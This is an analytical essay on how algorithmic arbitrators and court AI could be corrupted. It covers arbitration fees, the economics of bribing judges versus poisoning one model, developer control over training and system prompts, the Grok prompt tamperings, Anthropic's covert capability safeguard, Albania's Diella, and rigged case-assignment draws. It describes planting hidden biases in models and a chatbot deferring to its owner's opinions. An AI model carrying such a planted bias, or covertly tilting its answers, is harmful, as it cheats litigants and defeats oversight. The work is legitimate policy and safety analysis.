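The company that runs an algorithmic arbitrator can profit from its rulings, even though the software can't. Under version 1.1 of Fortuna Arbitration's rules for Arbitrus (2025), the closing fee in commercial claims of $500,000 or more is 1 per cent of the damages, up to $250,000, or $10,000 if the claimant gets nothing. The company would collect $200,000 for awarding $20 million and $10,000 for rejecting the claim. A federal judge who stood to earn $190,000 more from one result than another would have to step aside. Fortuna controlled the software and had a motive to adjust it to earn higher fees, but there is no evidence that it ever did.

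The same rules allow Fortuna to sell a party a prediction of how Arbitrus would rule before anyone files the case, and the buyer doesn't have to tell its opponent. Gandall and colleagues had suggested notifying everyone in the contract whenever one party asked for such a prediction, and had written that the first version of Arbitrus would not offer them. A business that buys many predictions can learn which arguments win and which claims to settle, so it legally gets part of what a briber pays for. France has banned software that predicts how individual judges will rule, as Keri Grieman, a legal researcher at Queen Mary University of London, notes in *Judge Dread: AI and Judicial Integrity*. That software guesses at a judge's rulings from the outside, whereas Fortuna would be predicting the rulings of an adjudicator it runs.

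The people who work on an algorithmic arbitrator can also be bribed. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) reported that humans would review the software's output at least in the initial phase, and the rules require a human to sign every award. Gandall and colleagues rely on the human reviewer to catch irrelevant citations and to be the last defence against attempts to trick the software. A dishonest reviewer could let a bad ruling through, and a dishonest engineer could rig the software to produce one.

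One argument that an algorithmic adjudicator is harder to bribe is that cheating leaves a trail in the code. FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, made up the size of its insurance fund with a line of code that multiplied the day's trading volume by a random number around 7,500. Anyone who knows the programming language can read that line, though it became public only at a criminal trial after the company had collapsed. A bias trained into a language model is harder to find because it is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read in this way. Records of the training might reveal it, if the engineer kept them and an investigator obtained them.

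A party who lost before Arbitrus would have trouble getting such records. She may ask Fortuna Arbitration for documents, but the company decides which ones are confidential, and she agrees in advance not to call its staff as witnesses in court. She can appeal internally for a breach of the rules or for three kinds of faulty output, but the listed grounds don't include bias or bribery. She could still ask a court to set the award aside for "evident partiality" under the Federal Arbitration Act, but the rules require her to finish the internal appeal first, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

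### What a fixed version guarantees

Hall's scheme would take some of this power away from the operator. Arbitrus has no such restriction, because the standard clause Fortuna gives customers for their contracts lets Fortuna use any AI system it owns, licenses or operates.

But locking a model also locks in any flaws it already has. If an engineer trained a preference for one company into the model in March and the market opened in June, the blockchain would prevent anyone from correcting that preference later. Hall considers poisoning the training data an expensive attack because the attacker must act long before the contract exists. This seems right for an outsider, but an engineer at the developer can alter the model directly, and a general preference for one company will be useful in contracts that nobody has written yet.

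A fixed version is also hard to check if only its developer can run it. The blockchain would record only the version's name, and traders would have to trust the developer's word that this version produced the answer, unless the developer also supplied some technical proof. The developer might also have withdrawn the version by the time the market needs it. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the run. This protects against a dishonest substitution, but not against a preference that somebody trained in beforehand.

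Hall's argument about predictable mistakes fails when someone has planted the mistake. Suppose bets on "Yes" and "No" each cost 50 cents and pay a dollar if correct, and the price reflects everything that traders know about the model's habits. One trader has secretly paid an engineer to make the model answer "No". He buys "No" and doubles his money at the expense of people who thought they had allowed for the model's faults. Even unintended faults are harder to allow for in ordinary contracts, because a café owner who orders one cold-storage unit won't study how a model reads ambiguous questions, as a professional trader may.

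Hall's scheme would also leave some important decisions to people: which models to trust, when to change the defaults, and what to do when the model gives an obviously wrong answer. Anyone who can declare an answer obviously wrong can overturn a ruling, and so becomes worth bribing.

### What it would cost to buy rulings

Since people can corrupt both kinds of adjudicator, the next comparison is cost. A briber who buys *N* rulings from human judges has an expected cost of *N*(*b* + *pD*), where *b* is the bribe per ruling, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect it, and *D* is the penalty. (Pahis used some of the same letters for other quantities.) If one model decides all the cases, he can corrupt it once at an expected cost of *F* + *qP*, where *F* is the one-off cost, *q* is the chance of detection, and *P* is the penalty. The two methods cost the same when *N* = (*F* + *qP*)/(*b*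 + *pD*).

In a purely hypothetical example, bribing a human adjudicator costs $50,000 per ruling, with a 2 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $50,000 + $20,000, or $70,000 per ruling. Corrupting the model costs $5 million, with a 20 per cent chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, for an expected cost of $7 million. The two methods therefore break even at 100 rulings.

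| Rulings bought | Cost with human judges | Cost with one model | Cost per ruling with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $700,000 | $7 million | $700,000 |
| 100 | $7 million | $7 million | $70,000 |
| 1,000 | $70 million | $7 million | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | $7 billion | $7 million | $70 |

On these figures, bribing the judge makes financial sense for someone with a single large lawsuit, but someone with thousands of small disputes would do better to manipulate the model. A supplier would not pay $70,000 to defeat a €3,000 claim but might well pay $70.

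*N* should count only the rulings that the corruption changes. A briber pays a human judge for cases he expects to lose, but a corrupted model also decides the many cases he would have won anyway. The National Arbitration Forum processed 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006, so $7 million would come to about $33 per case. But if most of the debtors owed the money, and the model's bias changed one result in a hundred, the cost would be about $3,300 per changed ruling, which is probably more than many of the debts were worth.

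The comparison also depends on how small a bribe human judges will accept. LeFevour made around $40 from each traffic case he fixed. If the risk of punishment added another $30 per case, a briber would need to fix 100,000 cases before corrupting a model became cheaper. At least at these prices, replacing that court with software would have made it harder to corrupt.

The $5 million is the least certain figure. A technician can add a sentence to a system prompt in a minute and might do it for much less. If *F* is $50,000 and the other figures stay the same, the break-even point drops to about 30 rulings, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the risk of punishment.

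The formula also makes bribing many judges look safer than it is, because it treats every bribe as a separate risk. If the authorities have an independent 2 per cent chance of detecting each of 100 bribes, they have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of detecting at least one. Whoever they catch can then testify about the other bribes, as corrupt judges have done.

When a model is corrupted, the size of the penalty can matter more than the chance of detection. Even if detection were certain, the break-even point would rise only from 100 rulings to about 214, because the briber pays the same $10 million penalty however many rulings he buys. If the law instead made him pay an amount *c* for each corrupted ruling, his expected cost would be *F* + *qcN*. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and *c* above $350,000, the expected penalty alone would exceed $70,000 a ruling, so corrupting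 the model would never be cheaper than bribing judges.

### Scale, discovery and repair

According to Transparency International, bribing a person might influence 100 people, while corrupting an algorithm can affect millions. These round numbers were chosen for effect, but the difference is real, because copies of one model could decide all the cases in a country, while a judge hears only her own. To corrupt a whole court system of human judges, a briber has to approach many of them, and any one might report him.

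The essay also argues that corruption becomes easier to hide when software replaces officials, because fewer people can report it and those who remain may lose the skill to notice it. Cases of bribed judges support this only in part, because many people who knew about the bribes kept quiet until they needed leniency themselves. An engineer who takes one payment to bias a model needs few accomplices, and those few may never face a charge that gives them a reason to talk. The engineer can also claim that the bias was an accident of training, which is plausible because many models have accidental biases.

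Once someone discovers the corruption, though, it is easier to remedy in software. Proof that a model was corrupted casts doubt on all of its rulings, whereas proof that one judge was corrupt is little evidence against the judge in the next courtroom. The operator can then replace the model for every future case, while prosecutors in Cook County had to convict the judges one by one.

Software could also make it easier to correct past rulings. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court dealt with Ciavarella's rulings as a group, but an operator that has kept the case files and an untampered version of the model can rerun the old cases and see which results differ. It would have to run each case several times, since the model's answers can vary by chance, and the parties would have to accept that the version used for the reruns had not been tampered with.

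Parties would also need a right to reopen old rulings. Under Fortuna Arbitration's rules, a party must appeal within 90 days of the final award, whatever the reason. If corruption stayed hidden for a year, parties could no longer appeal awards from roughly the first nine months.

### Whether bribery law reaches the engineer

The penalties in these calculations apply only if paying an engineer to alter a model is a crime, but legislators wrote the classic offence of bribery for officials. American federal law punishes bribes to a "public official", which includes people who act for the federal government in an official function. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the term to officers of a private non-profit organisation that distributed federal grant money, because they held a position of public trust. By that reasoning, the law might cover a contractor's engineer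 who maintains a model for a federal court. It probably wouldn't cover an engineer who trained a general-purpose model for a developer and never dealt with the court.

Private arbitration involves no public official, so prosecutors would need a law against bribery in business. The United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010 applies to private companies as well as public bodies, provided the person bribed is expected to act in good faith, impartially or in line with a position of trust. The Act seems to cover an engineer who takes money to bias an arbitration company's model. It is less clear that anyone expects an engineer at the model's developer to be impartial between two parties he has never heard of.

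In New York, commercial bribery means paying an employee without the employer's consent to influence his work. This covers the technician who took the supplier's money without the arbitration company's knowledge, but not a company that takes the money itself and describes the added sentence as a customisation for an important client. The café owner might have a claim for fraud, but she would first have to find out about the sentence.

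Laws against computer crime don't fully close this gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal statute, because he was entitled to use the database for his work. An engineer whose job is to retrain the model could make a similar argument, at least under that part of the statute.

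Prosecutors would also have to show what the payment was for. This was already hard in Ciavarella's case, where a federal jury acquitted him of bribery. A developer and a large customer already exchange money for legitimate work on a model, so a payment for a hidden bias could look like an ordinary payment for that work.

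## How much control does a model's developer have over its rulings?

A model's developer decides what the model learns, how it behaves and when it changes, so it doesn't need to bribe anyone to get a particular ruling. It may also care who wins some of the disputes the model decides. A court can easily check some of the developer's decisions but can barely check others, and the parties usually see less than the court does.

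### The developer's means of control

Outsiders know least about the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, runs to 319 pages but describes the data only briefly, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A court can tell from its website's logs whether Anthropic's crawler, the program that collects web pages, copied its judgments, but not whether the company kept them. If a developer filtered out rulings in favour of small customers, the café owner would have no list of documents to check for the missing rulings.

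Post-training gives a developer finer control than pre-training and takes far less data. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) write in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that a few dozen examples can teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions, and that making it talk like a cowboy is just as easy. Post-training can also change a model by accident. They link ChatGPT's heavy use of the word "delve" to the Kenyan and Nigerian workers who supplied much of its post-training data, since the word is common in business English there. Users noticed "delve" because it appeared so often, but a slightly generous reading of exclusion clauses would be much harder to spot.

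Some developers publish the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic began in 2022 with a list of rules, drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 it moved to a "constitution" that explains why the model should act in certain ways (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Anthropic says that Claude uses this document to write training examples and rank possible answers. A litigant can read the constitution but not the examples or the rankings. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) says that the document covers only mainline, general-purpose models. A model built specially for courts might therefore follow different principles.

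Giving a model reasons instead of rules also makes it harder to prove that its developer broke a promise. If a developer had promised that its model would read unclear exclusion clauses against whoever wrote them, the café owner could compare that promise with her ruling. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out factors for the model to weigh, so a ruling for either side could be consistent with it.

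A court knows what it writes in the system prompt, but it may not know what its vendor adds, or what the developer adds on its own servers before the text reaches the model. Litigants see none of this unless somebody publishes it, although users of public chatbots have sometimes obtained the prompt by asking the chatbot.

Developers also use filters to block certain requests or answers. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, which probably reflects the government's wishes more than the company's. Curl and colleagues found a similar refusal in an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini, when they asked it for examples of legislation that could inspire a law narrowly aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. When they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. They treat the refusal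 as filtering, but it could also have come from training or from chance, and they don't say how often they repeated the test. A judge would at least notice a refusal, but the litigants might not, because the judge could write the ruling herself or use another tool.

A developer can also weaken a model's answers without refusing requests. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a safeguard that did this in Claude Fable 5 when people wanted help building the most advanced language models. Users would not be able to see the safeguard at work, according to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would make answers less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or retraining a small set of weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability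 limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. The revised system card, dated 11 June, describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, from Anthropic's less powerful line.

The safeguard was unrelated to courts, but the same methods could make a model argue one company's case slightly worse. Knowing the exact weights would not rule this out, because models with the same weights can have different safeguards around them, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do.

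Random testing would probably miss a change this narrow. If 3 requests in 10,000 trigger it, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of triggering it, and would then have to notice that the answer was slightly worse. A tester who suspects the developer of favouring a particular company could do better by asking about that company.

Regular users sometimes notice unannounced changes to a model. According to Goldman, developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. A programmer who uses such a tool every day can compare this week's results with last week's, but the café owner has only one case and doesn't know how the model would have ruled on it a week earlier.

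### Asking a model what a text means

Judges have begun to ask commercial models what words mean. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, did so in two cases. In one, the question was whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract included installing an in-ground trampoline, and in the other, whether robbers who threaten people at gunpoint have physically restrained them. Courts often give words their ordinary meaning, which is roughly what most people would take them to mean, so a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might seem a good guide.

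Other judges are less sure. In *Ross v. United States*, judges on the District of Columbia's appeals court disagreed about using ChatGPT. The majority did not accept it as a reliable guide to common knowledge, while a dissenting judge used its answers to support his position. A concurring judge was optimistic about such tools if courts could solve the security and privacy problems.

Curl and colleagues argue that a judge who asks a commercial model for the ordinary meaning of a text gives part of her power to the model's developer. Pre-training alone might produce something like a record of how people write. But developers then train the model further to behave as they want, using examples from a small and unrepresentative group of people and, increasingly, from other models. The answers the judge gets have therefore been shaped by a private company with its own business interests. The judge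 can't check how it did so, and the public can't hold it to account.

This worries Curl and colleagues more than invented citations do, because those are random, whereas a company's influence could consistently favour its interests. An invented case is also easier to catch, since the other side's lawyer can look for it, while a reading of "transport disruption" that suits suppliers looks like any other reading.

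Curl and colleagues distinguish AI models from law clerks because judges vet, hire and employ their clerks, while the developer controls the model and can alter it at any time. Few people think judges abdicate their duty by having clerks do research and draft opinions. But most judges, Curl and colleagues write, would be unhappy to find a clerk taking instructions from OpenAI, even if the clerk had shown no bias towards the company. The distinction seems right for a model that runs on the developer's servers. If a court downloads a model with public weights, the developer can't change that copy afterwards, though the copy keeps whatever the developer trained into it.

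Judges also use dictionaries, which private companies publish too. Curl and colleagues answer that a dictionary only defines a word, whereas a model can say whether the word covers the facts of the case, so a judge is likely to defer to it more. A dictionary's definition also usually predates the dispute, and both parties can look it up. A model writes its answer for the case at hand and may give a different one if the judge rephrases the question.

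Some judges use corpus linguistics, searching large collections of real texts to see how people use a word. Curl and colleagues say that a corpus search is slow, expensive and technically confusing, whereas anyone can open ChatGPT. That convenience makes ChatGPT more tempting, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers are worse.

Curl and colleagues accept that models can help judges find historical sources and draft legal documents. But drafting is hard to separate from interpretation. A model that drafts the café ruling has to decide whether "transport disruption" covers a breakdown of the supplier's own lorry, even if the judge never asks it for a definition. If their argument is right, it applies to drafting tools such as Learned Hand as well as to judges who question a chatbot.

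### Dependence on a few suppliers

Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, warns of a slower process in *Without Fear or Favour* (2026), a speech she gave on 22 June. Courts might come to depend on a few proprietary systems, "updated invisibly and controlled externally". She calls this "system capture" and expects courts to adopt standard prompts first, then standard summaries and risk scores, and eventually standard outcomes. By then a court might still look independent but be unable to inspect, challenge or control the software it relies on.

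In Sharp's account, a developer can influence a model's rulings without wanting a particular party to win. Ordinary choices affect the model's output, including which material the developer leaves out, which answers it rewards in training and which sources it connects to the model. She suggests that a model built for speed and settlement may undervalue a public hearing. This influence is broader than capture in the sense of one interest's lasting influence, but it would make that kind of capture easier, because anyone who gained influence over the developer would also gain influence over the court.

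Sharp doesn't give an example of a court that has reached this point, and she thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,203 open cases at the end of December 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. That backlog could also lead to dependence, because a court that needed software to keep up with its cases would find it hard to drop a supplier it no longer trusted.

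Asking the model for its reasons would not solve the problem because, as Sharp points out, the explanation it gives afterwards may not be the reason for its original answer.

People subject to an algorithm's decision may see the result but not the reasons for it. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began to use a proprietary algorithm. She could see the new figure, but the vendor did not disclose the factors behind it. A federal court ruled in her favour because the secrecy created an unacceptable risk of arbitrary decisions. She could rely on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public bodies. A café owner who had agreed to private arbitration would probably have to rely on the contract and the limited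 grounds for setting an award aside.

### Three incidents at xAI

Some clear examples of changes inside a developer concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it when people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin took the removal as evidence that keeping prompts open works. But The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompt also told Grok not to display its instructions, which he said was meant to keep them from appearing in answers by accident.

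Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. On 16 May, xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

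In July 2025 the cause was different. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

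Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. He guessed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

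If xAI's explanations are true, a single employee changed what the chatbot told the public despite the company's review process. We have only the company's word that its leaders were not involved. The July incident also shows that publishing a system prompt doesn't reveal everything that shapes a model's answers, since the prompt contained nothing about Musk. Users found out because Grok displayed its searches. The same habit could be a serious problem in court, because if xAI were a party and had published its view of the dispute, the model might look up that view and treat it as guidance.

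None of these incidents involved a legal dispute, and no developer is known to have biased a court ruling. A court that wrote its own prompt might have avoided the February and May changes, because they were made in the chatbot's instructions. Musk also did not have full control over what Grok said. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted his views on immigration and transgender issues. When Fortune asked Grok about Musk in February 2025, it answered that he amplifies disinformation.

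These incidents became public because people found the answers or instructions strange enough to share. A model that slightly favoured one company when interpreting contracts would attract much less attention. So the lack of a known case of such bias in court is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, and courts have not used these models for long.

### Why a developer would usually leave a ruling alone

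Most developers have no reason to care whether the café owner gets her €3,000, and interfering with rulings would put their reputation at risk. Courts and businesses that found out could move to a competitor.

A developer that cares only about money will interfere with a ruling when its expected gain, *dV*, is greater than its expected loss, *qL*. Here *d* is how much interference raises its chance of getting the ruling it wants, *V* is what that ruling is worth to it, *q* is the chance that somebody discovers the interference, and *L* is what it would then lose. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is €500 million in lost business, *q* is 10%, and *d* is ten percentage points. The expected loss is €50 million, so the developer would interfere only if the ruling were worth more than €500 million to it. Nearly all disputes fall below that threshold, but a very large copyright claim against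 the developer itself would not.

The reaction to Claude Fable 5 shows that reputation can restrain a developer quickly. Goldman quotes critics including Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. But they knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the system card, and a developer that wanted to influence a ruling wouldn't disclose how it did so.

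Many of the critics also used Anthropic's models in their work and could switch to another developer's. The developer's customer here is the arbitration company, not the café owner, and the company might not object to a bias that favors the suppliers who send it cases.

The company also bears most of the loss, while an employee who takes a bribe risks his job and perhaps prosecution. An employee might accept €1 million to change a model in a way that could cost his employer €500 million. Reputation gives the company a good reason to watch its staff, but xAI's review process didn't stop the May 2025 change.

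Published principles make it more embarrassing for a developer to interfere with its model's rulings. According to Lawfare, Anthropic hopes that the core values in its constitution, such as being safe and ethical, will take priority over the company's other goals and policies. A developer that published this and then trained its model to favour the company in court would be breaking a public promise. This should deter it somewhat, as long as it thinks somebody might find out.

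### Disputes in which the developer has a stake

The developer's conflict of interest is clearest when it is a party to the case, for example when an author sues it for copyright infringement or a customer claims a refund. The conflict can extend to its owner's other businesses. Curl and colleagues warn that someone could train a model to interpret statutes and contracts in favour of Musk, Tesla and SpaceX, which are involved in many legal disputes. They think this would be as easy as the changes to Grok and impossible to detect. They probably overstate how easy it would be. Adding a conspicuous line to a prompt takes a minute, but training a model to favour a few companies in legal disputes, without affecting its other answers, would take more work.

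Investors and large customers create less obvious conflicts of interest. Suppose the café owner's supplier belongs to a retail group that pays the developer €200 million a year. Her €3,000 still doesn't matter to the developer, but keeping the group's business does, especially if the group faces thousands of similar claims. The court may not know about this relationship, and lawmakers would have to decide whether developers should disclose it.

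A developer may also care about a case between parties unconnected to it. A ruling on whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, or on who is liable for a chatbot's bad advice, could affect every developer. So could a ruling on a challenge to a law that regulates technology companies. The o3-mini refusal is a small sign that a model can respond differently when its maker is the target of such a law, whatever the cause.

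Disputes between AI companies are a particular worry, because Anthropic has already deliberately weakened a model's answers in this area. The company said it did so for safety reasons, fearing that it would speed up other developers that might not have comparable safeguards. Ball replied that such a policy strengthens the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Whatever the motive, the safeguard made the model less useful to Anthropic's competitors. Even a well-meaning developer might interfere if it believed that a ruling against it would be bad for the world.

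A human judge with shares in one of the parties would have to step aside. A court could do something similar by switching to another developer's model when the developer of its usual model has a stake in the case. This is difficult with a tool like Learned Hand, which combines models from three developers. The court would have to check all three developers for conflicts and know which model was used for which part of the draft. In a case about copyright in training data, all three developers might have an interest in the same result.

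## What if the government that runs the system is itself corrupt?

A court that distrusts a private developer can look for another, but it has fewer options if the government built the software, employs the technicians and appoints the people who would investigate them. Governments also have a stake in many disputes, such as tax appeals, criminal trials and challenges to public contracts. Albania is an early example of this problem, though its software was meant for public tenders, not courts.

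### Albania's software minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a cabinet that included Diella, software represented by a computer-generated woman in traditional dress. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu (2026), *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The software's main job would be to assess each bid independently (Akin Gump (2025), *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*). A week later the avatar gave a speech in parliament about helping people, not replacing them (Fortune (2025)).

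Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians obtain public services. It was developed by the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which is under the prime minister's authority. AKSHI also manages the state's databases and computer systems, and it helped automate tenders before Diella became a minister. A 2024 amendment to the procurement law created a legal basis for using AI in procurement, and AKSHI led the working group that settled the terms, according to European Movement Albania, a civil society organisation.

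Judging bids resembles adjudication in that an official applies published criteria to documents from rival companies and picks a winner. It differs from a court's work because the state is choosing its own supplier and nobody has to establish who broke a contract or a law. The criteria also tend to leave less room for argument than a phrase like "transport disruption". Price still decides most Albanian tenders, and only 5.5 per cent of procedures used the broader test of the most economically advantageous offer, according to the European Commission's 2026 report, as relayed in Tv Klan's *Nga privilegjet e investitorëve strategjikë te pastrimi i parave*. So we can learn more from Albania about who controls such software than about how a model would interpret the law.

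There is no public evidence that Diella has ever decided a tender. In February 2026 Shehu wrote that it was technically still a chatbot. In August the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By mid-November Rama was saying the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage, including evaluating bids. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, adds that people will still make the decisions. According to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of "next year", probably 2027.

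Rama has also promised that people will be able to check the software's work. In a speech published by Albania's Council of Ministers, he answered sceptics who say that people can manipulate algorithms by saying that every step would be auditable and the competent commission would make the final decision. When he announced a second system, Gjoni, he said that the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). These safeguards would be useful, but how much they help depends on who keeps the records, because an audit trail is of little use if the people it might incriminate can edit it.

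### The case against AKSHI's managers

On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced an operation against an alleged criminal network inside AKSHI. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led the network.

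The investigation covers 19 of AKSHI's own tenders, with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports accusations that the group chose winners in advance, inflated contract values, and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders. Some of the contracts were state secrets, so outsiders had little chance of noticing anything odd.

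French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of that decision. In November, Karçanaj, by then the former director, was still reporting to prosecutors under a court order, and the Albeu report *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* describes an ongoing investigation. IntelliNews wrote in August that prosecutors had charged the officials but nobody had yet been indicted, and the accusations remain unproven.

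The accusations concern AKSHI's purchases and are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. IntelliNews, drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. If the accusations are true, the people in charge of a system for judging tenders were rigging tenders themselves. Diella had not begun to evaluate bids, but once it did, they would have had both a motive and an opportunity to tamper with it.

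In early December 2025, before the raids, a Croatian satirical website made up a story that Diella itself had taken a bribe of 14 bitcoins. *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026) describes how a Russian propaganda network republished the joke as news in several languages, and how the speaker of Russia's lower house then told it to Vladimir Putin as a warning about AI.

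### Honest scoring of a rigged tender

Even if Diella had judged AKSHI's tenders and nobody had tampered with its code, much of the alleged scheme could still have worked. An impartial evaluator doesn't help a competitor who withdraws his appeal because someone threatened to kill him.

Prosecutors also suspect that officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a tender requires a certificate only one company holds. If that company bids €900,000 and two others bid €700,000 and €650,000, software that applies the criteria correctly will reject the two cheaper bids. Its log will contain no mistake, because the corruption happened earlier, when someone wrote the requirement.

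Rama's plan partly addresses this, because he also wants Diella to oversee the technical specifications and the calculation of price ceilings. That would take these decisions away from local officials, but it would also give whoever controls the software more decisions to sell.

The government's best argument is that the new system would protect bidders' documents, which an official can lose or alter today. Diella would collect the data from more than 40 public registers, so officials could no longer tamper with it, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. This should stop a clerk from demanding €500 to find a missing form. But someone who can change the registers could still enter a false tax debt, which could disqualify a company from every tender in the country even though the software read the register correctly. AKSHI,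 which runs the evaluator, also manages many of the state's databases, so it may control some of the data the evaluator relies on.

Past corruption could also enter the software through its training. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, warns that a model trained on tenders that companies won through hidden corruption will prefer the same companies and make the result look more legitimate. A court's model could learn the same way from rulings that judges had sold, even if nobody bribed the people who trained it.

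Keeping a human in charge of the final decision may unintentionally weaken regulation of the software. Brojka points out that the European Union's AI Act, which Albania will have to adopt if it joins, can exempt software from the duties for "high-risk" systems if it only prepares work that a person later reviews. Diella might qualify for this exemption even if the commission almost always followed its recommendations, which would mean the software was in practice choosing the winners.

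### Controlling the draw

Many courts already use software to decide which judge will hear a case. Random assignment protects against bribery only if the draw is fair. Someone who controls the draw can send a case to a judge who is already willing to rule the way they want, without tampering with the ruling itself.

Take a court with ten judges, one of whom takes bribes. The person who runs the program could improve on the honest odds of one in ten in several ways:

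- He can shrink the list. If he marks seven honest judges as sick or overworked, the corrupt one has a one-in-three chance.
- He can repeat the draw. If he can cancel a result and blame a technical fault, ten attempts will produce the corrupt judge at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.
- He can falsify workloads. Where the program favours judges with fewer open cases, he can make hers look emptier than it is.
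- He can predict the result. Most computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can work out when to file the case.

In each version the court can print a certificate showing that a computer chose the judge at random, and this may be true of the last draw. One lawyer in Pahis's sample had to bribe a supervising judge to steer his cases. With software, he could instead bribe the administrator, whom the parties have probably never heard of.

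Statistical checks would catch someone who rigged many case assignments. If the corrupt judge should hear a tenth of 50 cases involving government contractors, she should get about five, and the chance of an honest draw giving her 12 or more is around 0.3 per cent. Rigging only one very valuable case would leave no such pattern, since an honest draw would have given her that case one time in ten.

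A court can make the draw verifiable by publishing the program and the list of judges every morning, and taking the seed from a public lottery held after the filing deadline. Anyone could then repeat the calculation. The list would remain the weak point, because an outsider can't easily tell whether seven judges left off it were really ill.

### Judges compared with a computer

Software can also monitor judges after they get their cases. Ferrari and colleagues describe a Chinese system that alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation. Another, the Same Type Case Reference system, finds and analyses similar earlier cases and drafts judgments. They attribute China's wide use of such tools partly to the pressure of scale and standardisation, and partly to the government's wish to make the courts more legitimate.

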